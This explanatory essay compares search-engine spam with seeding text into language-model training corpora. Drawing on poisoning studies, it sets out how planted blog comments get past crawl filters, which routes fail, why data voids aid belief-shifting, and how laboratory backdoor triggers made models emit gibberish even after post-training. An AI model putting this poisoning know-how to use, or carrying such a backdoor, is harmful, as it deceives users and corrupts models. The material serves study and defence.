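# Top Ranking versus Corpus Inclusion: How the Goals of Web Spammers and Corpus Seeders Differ

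## What do a search spammer and a corpus seeder each want?

Search spam means web pages or links made to rank a page higher in search results than it deserves. The practice is almost as old as search engines, and a research field, adversarial information retrieval, has developed to fight it. Corpus seeding is the newer practice of publishing text on the web so that future language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will train on it.

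Search spammers and corpus seeders both exploit the fact that anyone can publish on the web, and both target a system that stands between writers and readers. Sometimes the same people do both. Their goals differ because the two systems work differently. A spammer needs a page to rank near the top of search results, while a seeder needs it to be included in a corpus.

### The two pipelines

A search engine and a corpus builder (a company or research group that assembles training text) both start with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. They then do different things with the downloaded pages.

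| Stage | Search engine | Corpus builder |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Crawls the web | Crawls the web, or takes pages from a public archive |
| Preparing | Indexes which words occur on which pages | Strips each page down to plain text |
| Sifting | Removes some spam and pushes other spam down the results | Drops pages that fail its filters, and removes duplicates |
| Using | Scores and orders the matching pages for each query | Mixes the surviving text and trains a model on it |
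| What the public sees | About ten links to a page of results | The model's answers |

In their survey *Adversarial Web Search*, Castillo and Davison (2011) list a search engine's tasks as gathering, indexing, filtering, retrieving and ranking. A spammer's success depends on the ranking. In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) describe a scheme in which the engine gives each page two scores. Relevance measures how well the page's words match the query, and importance measures the page's standing on the web as a whole, whatever the query.

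A classic measure of relevance, TF-IDF, takes each query word that occurs on the page, multiplies its frequency there (TF) by its rarity in the whole collection (IDF), and adds up the products:

TFIDF(page, query) = Σ TF(word) × IDF(word)

If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, TF is 0.2. If 4 documents out of 40 contain the word, IDF in this simple version is 10, and the page's score for "apple" is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The best-known measure of importance is PageRank, which rates a page by the number and the scores of the pages linking to it. The engine combines relevance and importance into one number and sorts by it. Later engines added many more signals, including records of what users click, but they still produce an ordered list. A page with a score of 2 may therefore rank first or five-hundredth, depending on the other pages' scores. Its rank matters a great deal because the user studies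 that Castillo and Davison cite show that searchers scan and click only the top few results.

A corpus builder produces a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text, mostly from the web, on which a language model first trains. Many builders start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Each release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed text through the later steps, using the filters of Dolma 3, an openly released corpus that takes 97% of its documents from Common Crawl.

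An extraction program first removes menus and other boilerplate and keeps the plain text. Simple rules then remove pages that come from blocklisted addresses or are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier puts the probability that it is English above 0.65 and the page contains at least two of the most common English words. Next, a quality classifier scores each remaining page, and pages that score below the threshold for their topic are removed. Deduplication then removes identical or nearly identical documents, and the rest go into the model's training mixture.

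An admission rule is any rule that decides whether a document enters a corpus, such as a blocklist or a quality cut-off. Inclusion means that a document survives crawling, extraction and filtering into the final corpus, and the inclusion rate is the share of candidate pages that end up there still containing the planted text. Inclusion doesn't depend on a query, and a corpus has no first page of results. Some builders use quality scores to give certain documents more weight than others, as Graf and colleagues note, but a document with little weight is still included.

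After pretraining, a model also goes through post-training, a round of training on instructions and feedback. This turns the model into an assistant and can weaken what it learned from the web.

Web text can also reach a chatbot's answers without being used in training, through live retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web as it answers. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the website of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy as an Israel-funded operation publishing AI-written essays. The site reached chatbots' answers through live retrieval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659*, testers found ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity citing it in reply to neutral questions.

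### A definition that presupposes ranking

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define web spamming as "actions intended to mislead search engines into ranking some pages higher than they deserve". This definition applies only to ranked results, where a page deserves the place it would hold if the engine judged its value correctly. More exactly, they write that the spammer inflates one of the two scores, obtaining an "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" for a page. By this standard, much of what search engine optimizers (consultants who help sites rank higher) sell as ethical practice is also spam, because it raises a page's score without improving the page.

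A spam page fails if nobody finds it. Most search spam exists to make money, and each visitor brings in very little. Castillo and Davison cite an estimate that in 2005 spammers earned a few dollars per sale through the partner programs of Amazon or eBay, about $6 per sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 per new member of a pornographic site. At those rates a spammer needs millions of page views. Political spammers have other goals but also depend on high rankings. As a joke during the American presidential election of 2004, bloggers and page authors around the world coordinated their links so that several search engines returned George W. Bush's home page as the first result for "miserable failure".

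Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also mention that spam enlarges the engine's index with useless pages, so every query takes more computing resources. Pages nobody sees are useless to the spammer unless they support other pages, as in a spam farm, a group of pages under one owner meant to raise the PageRank of a target page. A corpus seeder, by contrast, has achieved most of their goal once a page is in the collection, even if nobody visits it.

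Penalties also affect the two differently, for the same reason. A search engine can remove a page from its index or demote it, which means moving it down the results but keeping it in the index. Demotion takes away everything the spammer wanted, but the seeder loses only visitors they did not need, unless the corpus builder happens to check how the search engine judged the page.

The definition of spam also includes deceit ("mislead"), whereas a seeder need not deceive anybody. Someone who publishes a truthful essay under her own name, hoping that models will learn from it, is seeding. Her purpose distinguishes her from the millions of people whose pages enter training corpora without their thinking about it, and purpose is hard to establish from outside.

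### Who seeds

The clearest records come from governments and their contractors. In August 2025 Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, took on work for the State of Israel through the advertising company Havas. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) put the contract's value at $6 million up to the end of that year. Under the contract, quoted in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, the firm was to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The relationship has continued. In a June 2026 filing with the US Justice Department, Clock Tower X (2026) listed $4.5 million a month for digital advertising from April to October, as part of what it calls a campaign to combat anti-Semitism.

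The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* reports at least 11 sites, each with its own identity and a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on Israel's behalf. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he meant the sites to influence both search results and chatbots. He defended the work as openly correcting false claims.

On the evidence so far, this is only partly corpus seeding. The same contract called for search engine optimization, so the client also wanted ranking. The clause about GPT conversations specifies a result but not a method. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a search-modeling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built nine sites, then built a mock AI platform and tested whether it drew on them. That looks more like preparation for live retrieval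 than an attempt to get into training data. The Washington Examiner's reporters could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites, but this is also mainly evidence about live retrieval, since a model does not normally cite pages it absorbed in training. The pro-Russian Pravda network may be a purer case of seeding. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) coined the term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) for the network's suspected purpose.

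Marketers have an evident motive, since companies stand to gain if chatbots recommend their products, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). The closest thing to a real example seems to have been accidental. DFRLab's researchers gave a company's name to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training that continues whatever text a user gives it. The model filled in the phone number and web address from the company's announcements. Public relations firms connected with Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network of sites that also carries paid press releases, had put those announcements online, and Common Crawl had archived them.

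The advertisers were paying for publicity, and nothing indicates that they had language models in mind. The model's training data may also have included the same details in other copies on the web. Still, ordinary commercial text evidently got past Meta's filters and the model retained it, so a marketer who intended this could hope for the same result.

Saboteurs want the model to fail. Graf and colleagues treat this as one of an attacker's two broad aims, the other being to reach a model's users with particular claims or recommendations. A saboteur might want a model to comply with harmful requests, or to produce nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that users get no useful answer on those subjects. The strongest evidence for this kind of attack comes from the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a set phrase, and the models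 still did so after post-training. However, the researchers placed the text in the training data themselves, so they did not test whether a saboteur could get it there through the open web.

The same caution applies to people who write in the hope of giving future models a better character, though their hope has some experimental support. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of discussion of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if most of it describes AI systems behaving badly, a model may learn that bad behavior is expected of it. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on corpora with varying amounts of such discussion. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models' own behavior notably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the score for misaligned behavior from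 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced both effects but did not eliminate them.

Tice and colleagues address their advice to developers, who can set the proportions of a corpus. A volunteer with a website can add documents but can't set the proportions. The experiment suggests that her documents could have the kind of effect she hopes for, but it doesn't show whether she could publish enough of them.

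### What a seeder may want from the model

A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a set phrase, the trigger, is in the prompt. The gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was an example. A backdoor suits a saboteur because anyone who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing wrong. It also needs few documents. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which 250 were enough. But somebody has to supply the trigger, either the attacker or a user who can be expected to type it.

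A propagandist or a marketer instead wants a belief shift, a change in what the model asserts or prefers when anyone gives it an ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by asking models to compare two products or two factual claims, and found that the poisoned models consistently favored the side the attacker had chosen. Graf and colleagues used pairs of companies, such as Citroën and Renault or Boeing and Airbus, and checked which name the model rated as more likely in otherwise identical sentences. To shift a belief, the planted text must compete with everything else in the corpus on the subject, so a seeder's prospects should be best in a data void, a topic on which few reliable pages exist. DFRLab gives Russian claims about American-Ukrainian biological laboratories as an example, because there is so little reporting on them from other sources.

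Changing how models portray themselves also needs no trigger, but because the subject is the model's own conduct, the seeded text competes with everything people have written about AI, presumably including fiction. The developer's post-training also directly affects how an assistant behaves, which may be one reason the effects that Tice and colleagues measured shrank at that stage. Someone hoping to improve the character of future models therefore has a hard task, though developers have less reason to resist her than to resist a propagandist.

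For all these purposes, a page can be worth publishing even if no one ever opens it, whereas a search spammer's target page needs visitors. In search rankings, pages compete for about ten places per query, so each newcomer pushes another out, but any number of pages can meet a corpus's admission rule at once. This suggests that inclusion is a much lower bar than ranking, a claim that needs testing.

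## What does it take to reach the first page of search results?

The user studies mentioned earlier show that searchers click mostly on the top few results. How steeply clicks fall off below those results partly determines how much harder it is for a page to rank high than to get into a corpus.

### Clicks by position

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tracked the Google searches of 1,065 American desktop users for two weeks each in January and February 2026. Participants installed a Chrome extension that logged their searches, the results on each page and the links they followed. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google has shown with many searches since 2024, and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of this group noticed no change or were unsure. Their clicks show how much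 traffic a place in the results brings when no summary appears above it.

The figures below cover only searches where Google showed an overview at the top of the page, or would have without the extension.

| Position of the result | Clicks per search, overview hidden | Clicks per search, overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4, 5 and 6, each | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 |
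| 7 and lower, together | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 |

With the overview hidden, the first result received about half of the clicks in this table, and the top three received about four fifths. (The table leaves out clicks on links elsewhere on the page.) Most result pages listed between seven and ten unpaid results. Agarwal and Sen group the seventh result with everything below it, so they have no separate figure for the second page. But if that whole group drew at most three clicks per hundred searches, a single place on the second page is presumably worth very little.

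### What AI summaries have changed

AI Overviews have made even first place less valuable. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, drawn from a Pew Research Center panel meant to represent the population. About 18% of their Google searches produced an overview. Users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits.

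These are correlations. Longer queries and queries that begin with a question word are more likely to produce an overview, and people who ask such questions may want a quick answer anyway. The difference in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the form of the query and each user's habits. They collected the result pages in April, after the searches, so some pages may have differed from what users saw.

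Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids both problems because it randomly assigned who saw overviews and its extension recorded each page as it appeared. On queries that triggered an overview, users who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for users whose extension hid it. Overviews cut these clicks by about 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike on queries that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that overviews caused the drop. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews now affect a much larger share of searches than in Pew's data, at least among these participants, whose queries triggered one about 42% of the time.

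A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. They averaged 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 for users of ordinary search. But many left the experiment or found ways around the extension, so the people who stayed may not be typical.

A spammer might instead try to get a page cited in the overview, but the page may still need to rank well. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google describes the citations as coming from "top web results", and that the summaries resemble live retrieval more than answers from a model's memory. Citations don't follow ranking closely, however. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), Reddit is among the sources that overviews cite most often, although it doesn't rank near the top for many searches. Unlike a spammer, Reddit has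 a data-sharing agreement with Google.

Citations in overviews also bring few visitors. Agarwal and Sen found that they produced only about 8% of all clicks. This is a problem for somebody who sells handbags, but a propagandist may not mind, since a reader who believes the summary has received the message without visiting the page.

### PageRank and the optimal spam farm

To see why a high place is expensive, it helps to look at one score in detail. PageRank models a reader who wanders the web at random. At each step, with probability *c*, the reader follows one of the links on the current page, choosing among them with equal chances. With probability 1 − *c*, the reader jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. The constant *c* is called the damping factor, and 0.85 is a common choice. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. On a web of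 *N* pages:

PR(page) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ PR(linking page) / (number of links on the linking page)

The sum runs over all pages that link to the page in question. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the scores of all pages add up to 1, so the average score is 1/N, which is a convenient unit.

Spammers can exploit the formula because every page, even a worthless one, receives (1 − c)/N from random jumps and can pass most of that on to another page. Someone who creates many such pages can therefore collect their small scores on one page.

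Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to do this. In their model, a spam farm consists of one target page and *k* boosting pages. They proved that the target scores highest under the following conditions:

- every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else;
- the target links back to some or all of the boosting pages, and to no page outside the farm;
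- any links that the spammer obtains from other people's pages point to the target.

The score follows from two short equations. Suppose that there are no outside links and that the target links to all *k* boosting pages. Call the target's score *t* and the score of each boosting page *b*. The target divides its score equally among the boosting pages, and each of them passes its whole score to the target, in both cases reduced by the factor *c*:

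b = (1 − c)/N + c × t/k

t = (1 − c)/N + c × k × b

Putting the expression for *b* into the second equation gives t = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c²t. Since 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c), this simplifies to:

t = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

The target links back to the pages that link to it because the score it passes on would otherwise never return to it. With c = 0.85, these links back multiply the target's score by about 3.6.

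A farm with 100 boosting pages gives its target a score (0.85 × 100 + 1)/1.85 ≈ 46 times the average. Each additional boosting page adds about 0.46 times the average. For the target to score 100,000 times the average, the number of boosting pages k must satisfy 0.85k + 1 = 185,000, so the spammer needs about 217,600 of them.

Links from outside the farm can replace many boosting pages. If outside links bring a total PageRank of λ to the target, they raise its score by cλ/(1 − c²). If an outside page has 1,000 times the average score and 50 links, each link passes on 20 times the average score and raises the target's score as much as 133 boosting pages would. This helps explain why spammers post links in blog comments and guest books, or buy expired domains to which other sites still link, practices that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe in their taxonomy.

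### A contest for ten places

The 100,000 in this example is only useful if the competing pages score less. On a web of one billion pages, a target with 100,000 times the average score holds 0.01% of all PageRank. If the web grows to ten billion pages and the farm stays the same, the target still scores 100,000 times the average, but its share of all PageRank falls to 0.001%. An honest site that gains links in proportion to the growth of the web keeps its share and may now overtake the target. To hold 0.01%, the spammer would need about 2.18 million boosting pages, ten times as many as before. (In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, the number of documents needed stayed roughly the same as the corpus grew.)

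Rivals force the same kind of spending. If another spammer builds a farm of 250,000 boosting pages for the same query, its target scores about 115,000 times the average and moves ahead. The owner of the smaller farm must add more than 32,000 pages to regain the lead, and the rival can then add more too. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that every farm has a maximum size, because domain registration, hosting, hardware and the spammer's time cost money. The spammer with the larger budget can push the other down the page.

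Spammers can also cooperate. Suppose two of them each own a farm with 1,000 boosting pages. Separately, each target scores 460 times the average PageRank. If the targets link to each other and drop their links back to the boosting pages, both rise to 851 times the average. The farms' total PageRank doesn't change, but less of it goes to the boosting pages, which don't need to score well. This may lift both targets above honest pages, but if both spammers want first place for the same query, one of them still has to take second.

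These numbers illustrate the pressure on a spammer, but they don't measure what it takes to rank on today's Google, because PageRank is only one of many signals that search engines combine. An engine that recognizes a link farm can also ignore its links or demote its target page. Spammers still compete for rank, but these factors make the effort required harder to calculate.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's taxonomy includes an important exception, in which spammers fill a page with a huge number of unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries. Such a page cannot reach the first page of results for an ordinary query, because thousands of other pages are more relevant and more important. But if the query contains a rare term, perhaps only a couple of pages contain it, so even a spam page with low scores appears among the top results. Spammers can get the same result by copying a real text on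 a little-covered topic and inserting their own words.

Few pages compete for a rare query, but few people search for it. A spammer who needs sales must therefore draw visitors from a great many rare queries, which is why whole dictionaries are useful. Someone who wants to reach only the few people who search for an obscure claim can manage with a single page, and may find ranking it almost as easy as getting it into the index.

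### What spam campaigns cost and earn

The best measurements of this contest come from the trade in counterfeit luxury goods. For *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues chose 100 search terms for each of 16 brands or product groups, such as Louis Vuitton and sunglasses, and checked Google's top 100 results for each term every day from November 2013 to July 2014. They looked for doorways, pages that show keyword-filled text to Google's crawler but send human visitors to a shop. They found 27,000 doorways leading to 7,484 shops and traced more than half of the 2.7 million spam results to 52 campaigns.

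The campaigns competed with each other as well as with honest sites. Fourteen of them targeted searches for Louis Vuitton and 17 targeted searches for Ugg boots. When Wang and colleagues searched Google for "cheap louis vuitton", seven of the ten results were fraudulent. Getting into the top ten was generally harder than getting into the top 100. In searches for Beats by Dre headphones, spam made up at most 23% of the top ten results but up to 37% of the top 100.

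Wang and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of doorways a campaign used and its success. The MOONKIS campaign held its place in the headphone results from the start of 2014 with 95 doorways, while two others targeting the same searches used 439 and 926. One reason may be that most doorways were hacked sites. A spammer who breaks into an established website inherits its good standing with the search engine, so a few such sites could outperform a large farm of new pages. This explanation fits the arithmetic of outside links, though the study did not test it.

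The profits can be large. Wang and colleagues give the example of a $2,400 handbag whose counterfeit sells for $250 and typically costs as little as $20 to make. To estimate sales, they placed test orders at the same shop at different times and compared the order numbers. The difference is an upper limit on the number of orders in between, because a shop assigns a number before the customer pays. At their peak, the handful of shops they sampled from each of four campaigns took between about 6 and 25 orders a day.

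One shop selling counterfeit Chanel goods left its visitor statistics public. It received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and Wang and colleagues estimated about one order per 151 visits, or roughly 620 orders. At the handbag's margin of $230, each visit would have been worth about $1.50 before marketing and payment processing costs. Amazon's and eBay's partner programs paid a few dollars per sale in 2005, so counterfeiters could profit from much less traffic than spammers who relied on those programs.

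Total revenue is harder to estimate. One supplier, which worked with a large Louis Vuitton campaign, let anybody look up shipments on its website, and the records show 256,000 parcels delivered in nine months. If every parcel had contained a $250 handbag, revenue would have been about $7 million a month, but the actual mix of goods is unknown, and the supplier may have served shops that did not depend on search. The figure is at least plausible. *Knock It Off* (Der, Saul and colleagues, 2014) puts the revenue of prominent counterfeit-selling programs at millions of dollars a month, though those programs found their customers through email spam.

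Success in search did not last long. Wang and colleagues defined a campaign's peak as the shortest period that contains at least 60% of its spam results, and peaks lasted 51 days on average. Among the larger campaigns, they ranged from 4 to 156 days. By the time brand owners persuaded a court to seize a shop's domain, the shop had been visible in the search results for about two months on average. A replacement domain cost a few dollars, and campaigns often had one ready. In one case the operators redirected their doorways to a new shop within 24 hours. Each page therefore cost a campaign little, but the campaign had to keep replacing shops and regaining its places in the results for as long as it wanted customers.

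In the four campaigns that Wang and colleagues compared most closely, orders also tended to rise and fall with the number of spam results. In the clearest case, a large campaign called KEY, most pages dropped out of the top 100 in December 2013, orders slowed soon afterwards, and the shops stopped processing purchases. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages, warning labels had put customers off, or the operators had given up.

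The MOONKIS campaign is hard to explain if only the first page counts. For most of March 2014 it had almost nothing in the top ten but hundreds of results in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Wang and colleagues concluded that lower rankings can be valuable too. Hundreds of them might bring a useful number of visitors. But the campaign may also have ranked highly for search terms that the study did not monitor. This seems quite possible, because the Chanel shop's statistics listed 174 doorways that sent it visitors, and the researchers' daily searches had found only 83 of them.

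### When engines sold inclusion separately

In the early years of web search, some engines charged separately for inclusion and for ranking. In July 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that engines were passing off advertisements as ordinary results. Information Today reported that most of the major engines and directories used the two practices in the complaint, paid placement and paid inclusion.

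FTC staff defined paid placement and paid inclusion in their reply of June 27, 2002. Under paid placement, a site pays to rank higher in the results than it would by relevance alone. Under paid inclusion, a site pays to enter the index, the pool of pages from which the engine draws its results, when the engine might otherwise have left it out or added it later. Some inclusion programs offered a faster review, more frequent crawler visits, or coverage of pages deeper in a site. In others, the engine listed only sites that had paid.

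The staff recommended no formal action against the seven companies in the complaint, but they distinguished paid placement from paid inclusion. Paid placement needed a clear label, because searchers would otherwise reasonably assume that the engine had ranked the results impartially. Paid inclusion could benefit searchers by bringing more sites into the index, as long as it did not distort the ranking. The staff still wanted engines to explain paid inclusion plainly, and found that none of the named engines that used it did so adequately.

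According to ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 2*, all the major engines that sold paid inclusion maintained that it gave no advantage in ranking. If that was true, a site owner who paid for inclusion still had to outrank competing pages to get visitors.

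## What does it take to get text into a training corpus?

Corpus builders don't sell inclusion as early search engines did, so a seeder's text has to get through crawling, extraction and filtering. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HALFLIFE to estimate how often that happens. It follows planted text from a web page towards the final corpus and calculates the share left after each stage.

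### Comments on other people's pages

A seeder could build a website, but Graf and colleagues studied posting comments under other people's articles and blog posts instead. They assume the attacker has an ordinary visitor's access to the web, can automate the posting, and can run the filtering tools that open projects publish. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the training pipeline.

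HALFLIFE splits the chance of inclusion into three factors:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor covers only the pages left over from the previous stage, so they can be multiplied.

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for traces of commenting software and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

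For the second, they posted nothing on the live web, to avoid harming real sites. They took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program that Dolma 3's builders used. The program kept the planted text 71.9% of the time. They also posted comments on private installations of WordPress, the most common blogging software in their data, and confirmed that the comments appeared in the extracted text.

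The third factor covers Dolma 3's filters, which reject most pages.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Pages left from 1 million crawled |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages, and 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference. Deduplication did not change the result.

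### A share of what?

The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, including the 96.6% without comments, and it assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has comments. In a Common Crawl release of 2 billion pages, that attacker would post about 68 million comments and get planted text onto about 2.7 million pages in the corpus. The rate per comment is much higher, since about one in 25 comments that appear on a page (0.719 × 0.055) ends up in the corpus.

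Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3 and was a target in earlier work on poisoning. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of documents in the finished corpus. The comparison still holds, because filters discard most crawled pages and those with planted comments would presumably make up more than 0.13% of what remains.

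The first factor is a bigger problem. Graf and colleagues counted pages that display comments, but some of those pages no longer accept new ones or accept them only from registered users. Their appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, and 84,429 of them (about 23%) had a form that anyone could use without an account. (These counts exceed the 181,857 pages scanned in the main text, so they must come from another sample or contain an error.) If the same proportion holds, comments posted without an account could reach only about 0.03% of crawled pages, less than half of Wikipedia's figure. Some sites also block bots in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't reveal. The crawler also has to return after the comment goes up and before a moderator deletes it, and HALFLIFE has no factor for this.

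The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. A seeder who comments on a good page therefore benefits from its quality, much as spammers who broke into established websites benefited from those sites' standing with Google.

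The estimate also rests on a single set of filters and on the assumption that Common Crawl resembles what AI companies collect with their own crawlers. The choice of extraction program affects how much text is kept. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper that promotes its authors' own filtering pipeline, compared several programs on the same 10,000 Common Crawl files. Resiliparse, the program in Graf and colleagues' test, kept 279 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Trafilatura, a stricter program that other builders use, kept 137 billion. It may well remove more of the comments, but neither paper tested this.

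Some corpus builders also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 300 pages for each type of planted text. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of pages, while trigger phrases for unlocking harmful answers survived in only 6.7% and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore hinders someone planting a backdoor far more than someone trying to shift a model's beliefs.

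### Why advertisements failed

Anyone can pay to have advertisements appear on thousands of other people's pages, but the text of programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place on a page while it loads, doesn't seem to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the crawl and no text advertisements in any of them. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. The crawler stores a page as the server sends it and doesn't run the scripts that fetch the advertisement, so the extraction program has no advertisement text to extract.

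Some other crawlers run scripts, so Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame, which browsers isolate from the rest of the page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, with nothing from advertisers.

These frames keep ads out of training data, though the advertising industry built them for other reasons. In search, by contrast, paid placement is the simplest way to the top of the page. Graf and colleagues left out advertising that publishers handle themselves, such as sponsored articles. The text of a sponsored article is part of the page, so it may get into training data, as the paid press releases that DFRLab traced to Llama 3.1 apparently did.

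### A check against real pages

Some people have planted text on the live web, so we can see what happened to it. Opponents of AI have built tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages, and poisoning services, which give crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of such tools at eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed.

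Common Crawl had stored output from three of the eight addresses. Between January and June 2026 it captured 704 pages there, of which 564 were distinct. Of the other five addresses, one blocked AI crawlers, one needed a browser to display its text, one returned only a "too many requests" error, one served normal blog pages, and one did not appear in Common Crawl's records. Text has to be readable to a crawler that visits, whatever filters are applied later.

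Zhang and colleagues then searched for tool output in FineWeb, an openly released corpus drawn entirely from Common Crawl. Only one of the three addresses, a tarpit called Nepenthes, had pages in Common Crawl early enough for the released version. The two crawls they searched held 36 Nepenthes pages, one of which was in FineWeb. That page was nonsense that a program had assembled from fragments of real prose, and FineWeb's language filter had rated it English with 98.5% confidence.

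One page in 36 is about 3%, which matches the share of archived Nepenthes pages that survived when Zhang and colleagues ran them through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. A single page can't confirm a rate, but it does show inclusion in a real corpus, not just in a simulation. The text wasn't designed to pass a filter, since the tarpit is meant to waste a crawler's time.

### How much text do the filters keep?

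These rates for planted text are hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary pages. Three open projects report how much of their starting material they kept. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models trained on Dolma 3, measures this in documents. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM, a test bed for comparing ways to filter a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, and offered their own selection, DCLM-Baseline. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) started from the same pool in *Essential-Web v1.0*.

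| Corpus | Starting material | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, web text before the quality cut | 252.6 billion documents | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |
| Essential-Web | 240 trillion tokens | 24 trillion | about 10% |

The last two projects may count tokens slightly differently, but a sixfold difference is too large for that to explain. Some corpus builders filter more strictly than others. In another example from Gowtham and colleagues, FineWeb's rules kept 170 billion tokens of the release that Graf and colleagues sampled, while DCLM's kept 40 billion.

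A single builder can also set very different standards for inclusion. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. An offshoot, FineWeb-Edu, uses a classifier to keep pages with educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that this leaves 5.4 trillion tokens at a cut-off score of 2 and 1.3 trillion at a cut-off of 3.

Most of the pages Dolma 3's builders dropped were not spam in the search engine's sense. Blocklists of web addresses removed only about 1% of the pool, while rules on length removed 40% and rules against pages full of symbols removed another 22%. Deduplication then cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, partly because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly.

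An original page in English therefore has a much better chance than the totals suggest. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), about 40% of all documents pass FineWeb's language filter, so a builder who wants English excludes more than half of the web by language alone. In their tarpit study, Zhang and colleagues also ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages, 28.1% of them in English, through their reconstructions of three pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the pages, and the pipeline for C4, an older corpus, kept 15.3%. If all the surviving pages were in English, FineWeb's pipeline kept about three in ten of the English pages and C4's kept more than half. DCLM's pipeline kept 0.2%, but in a sample this small that is only about four pages.

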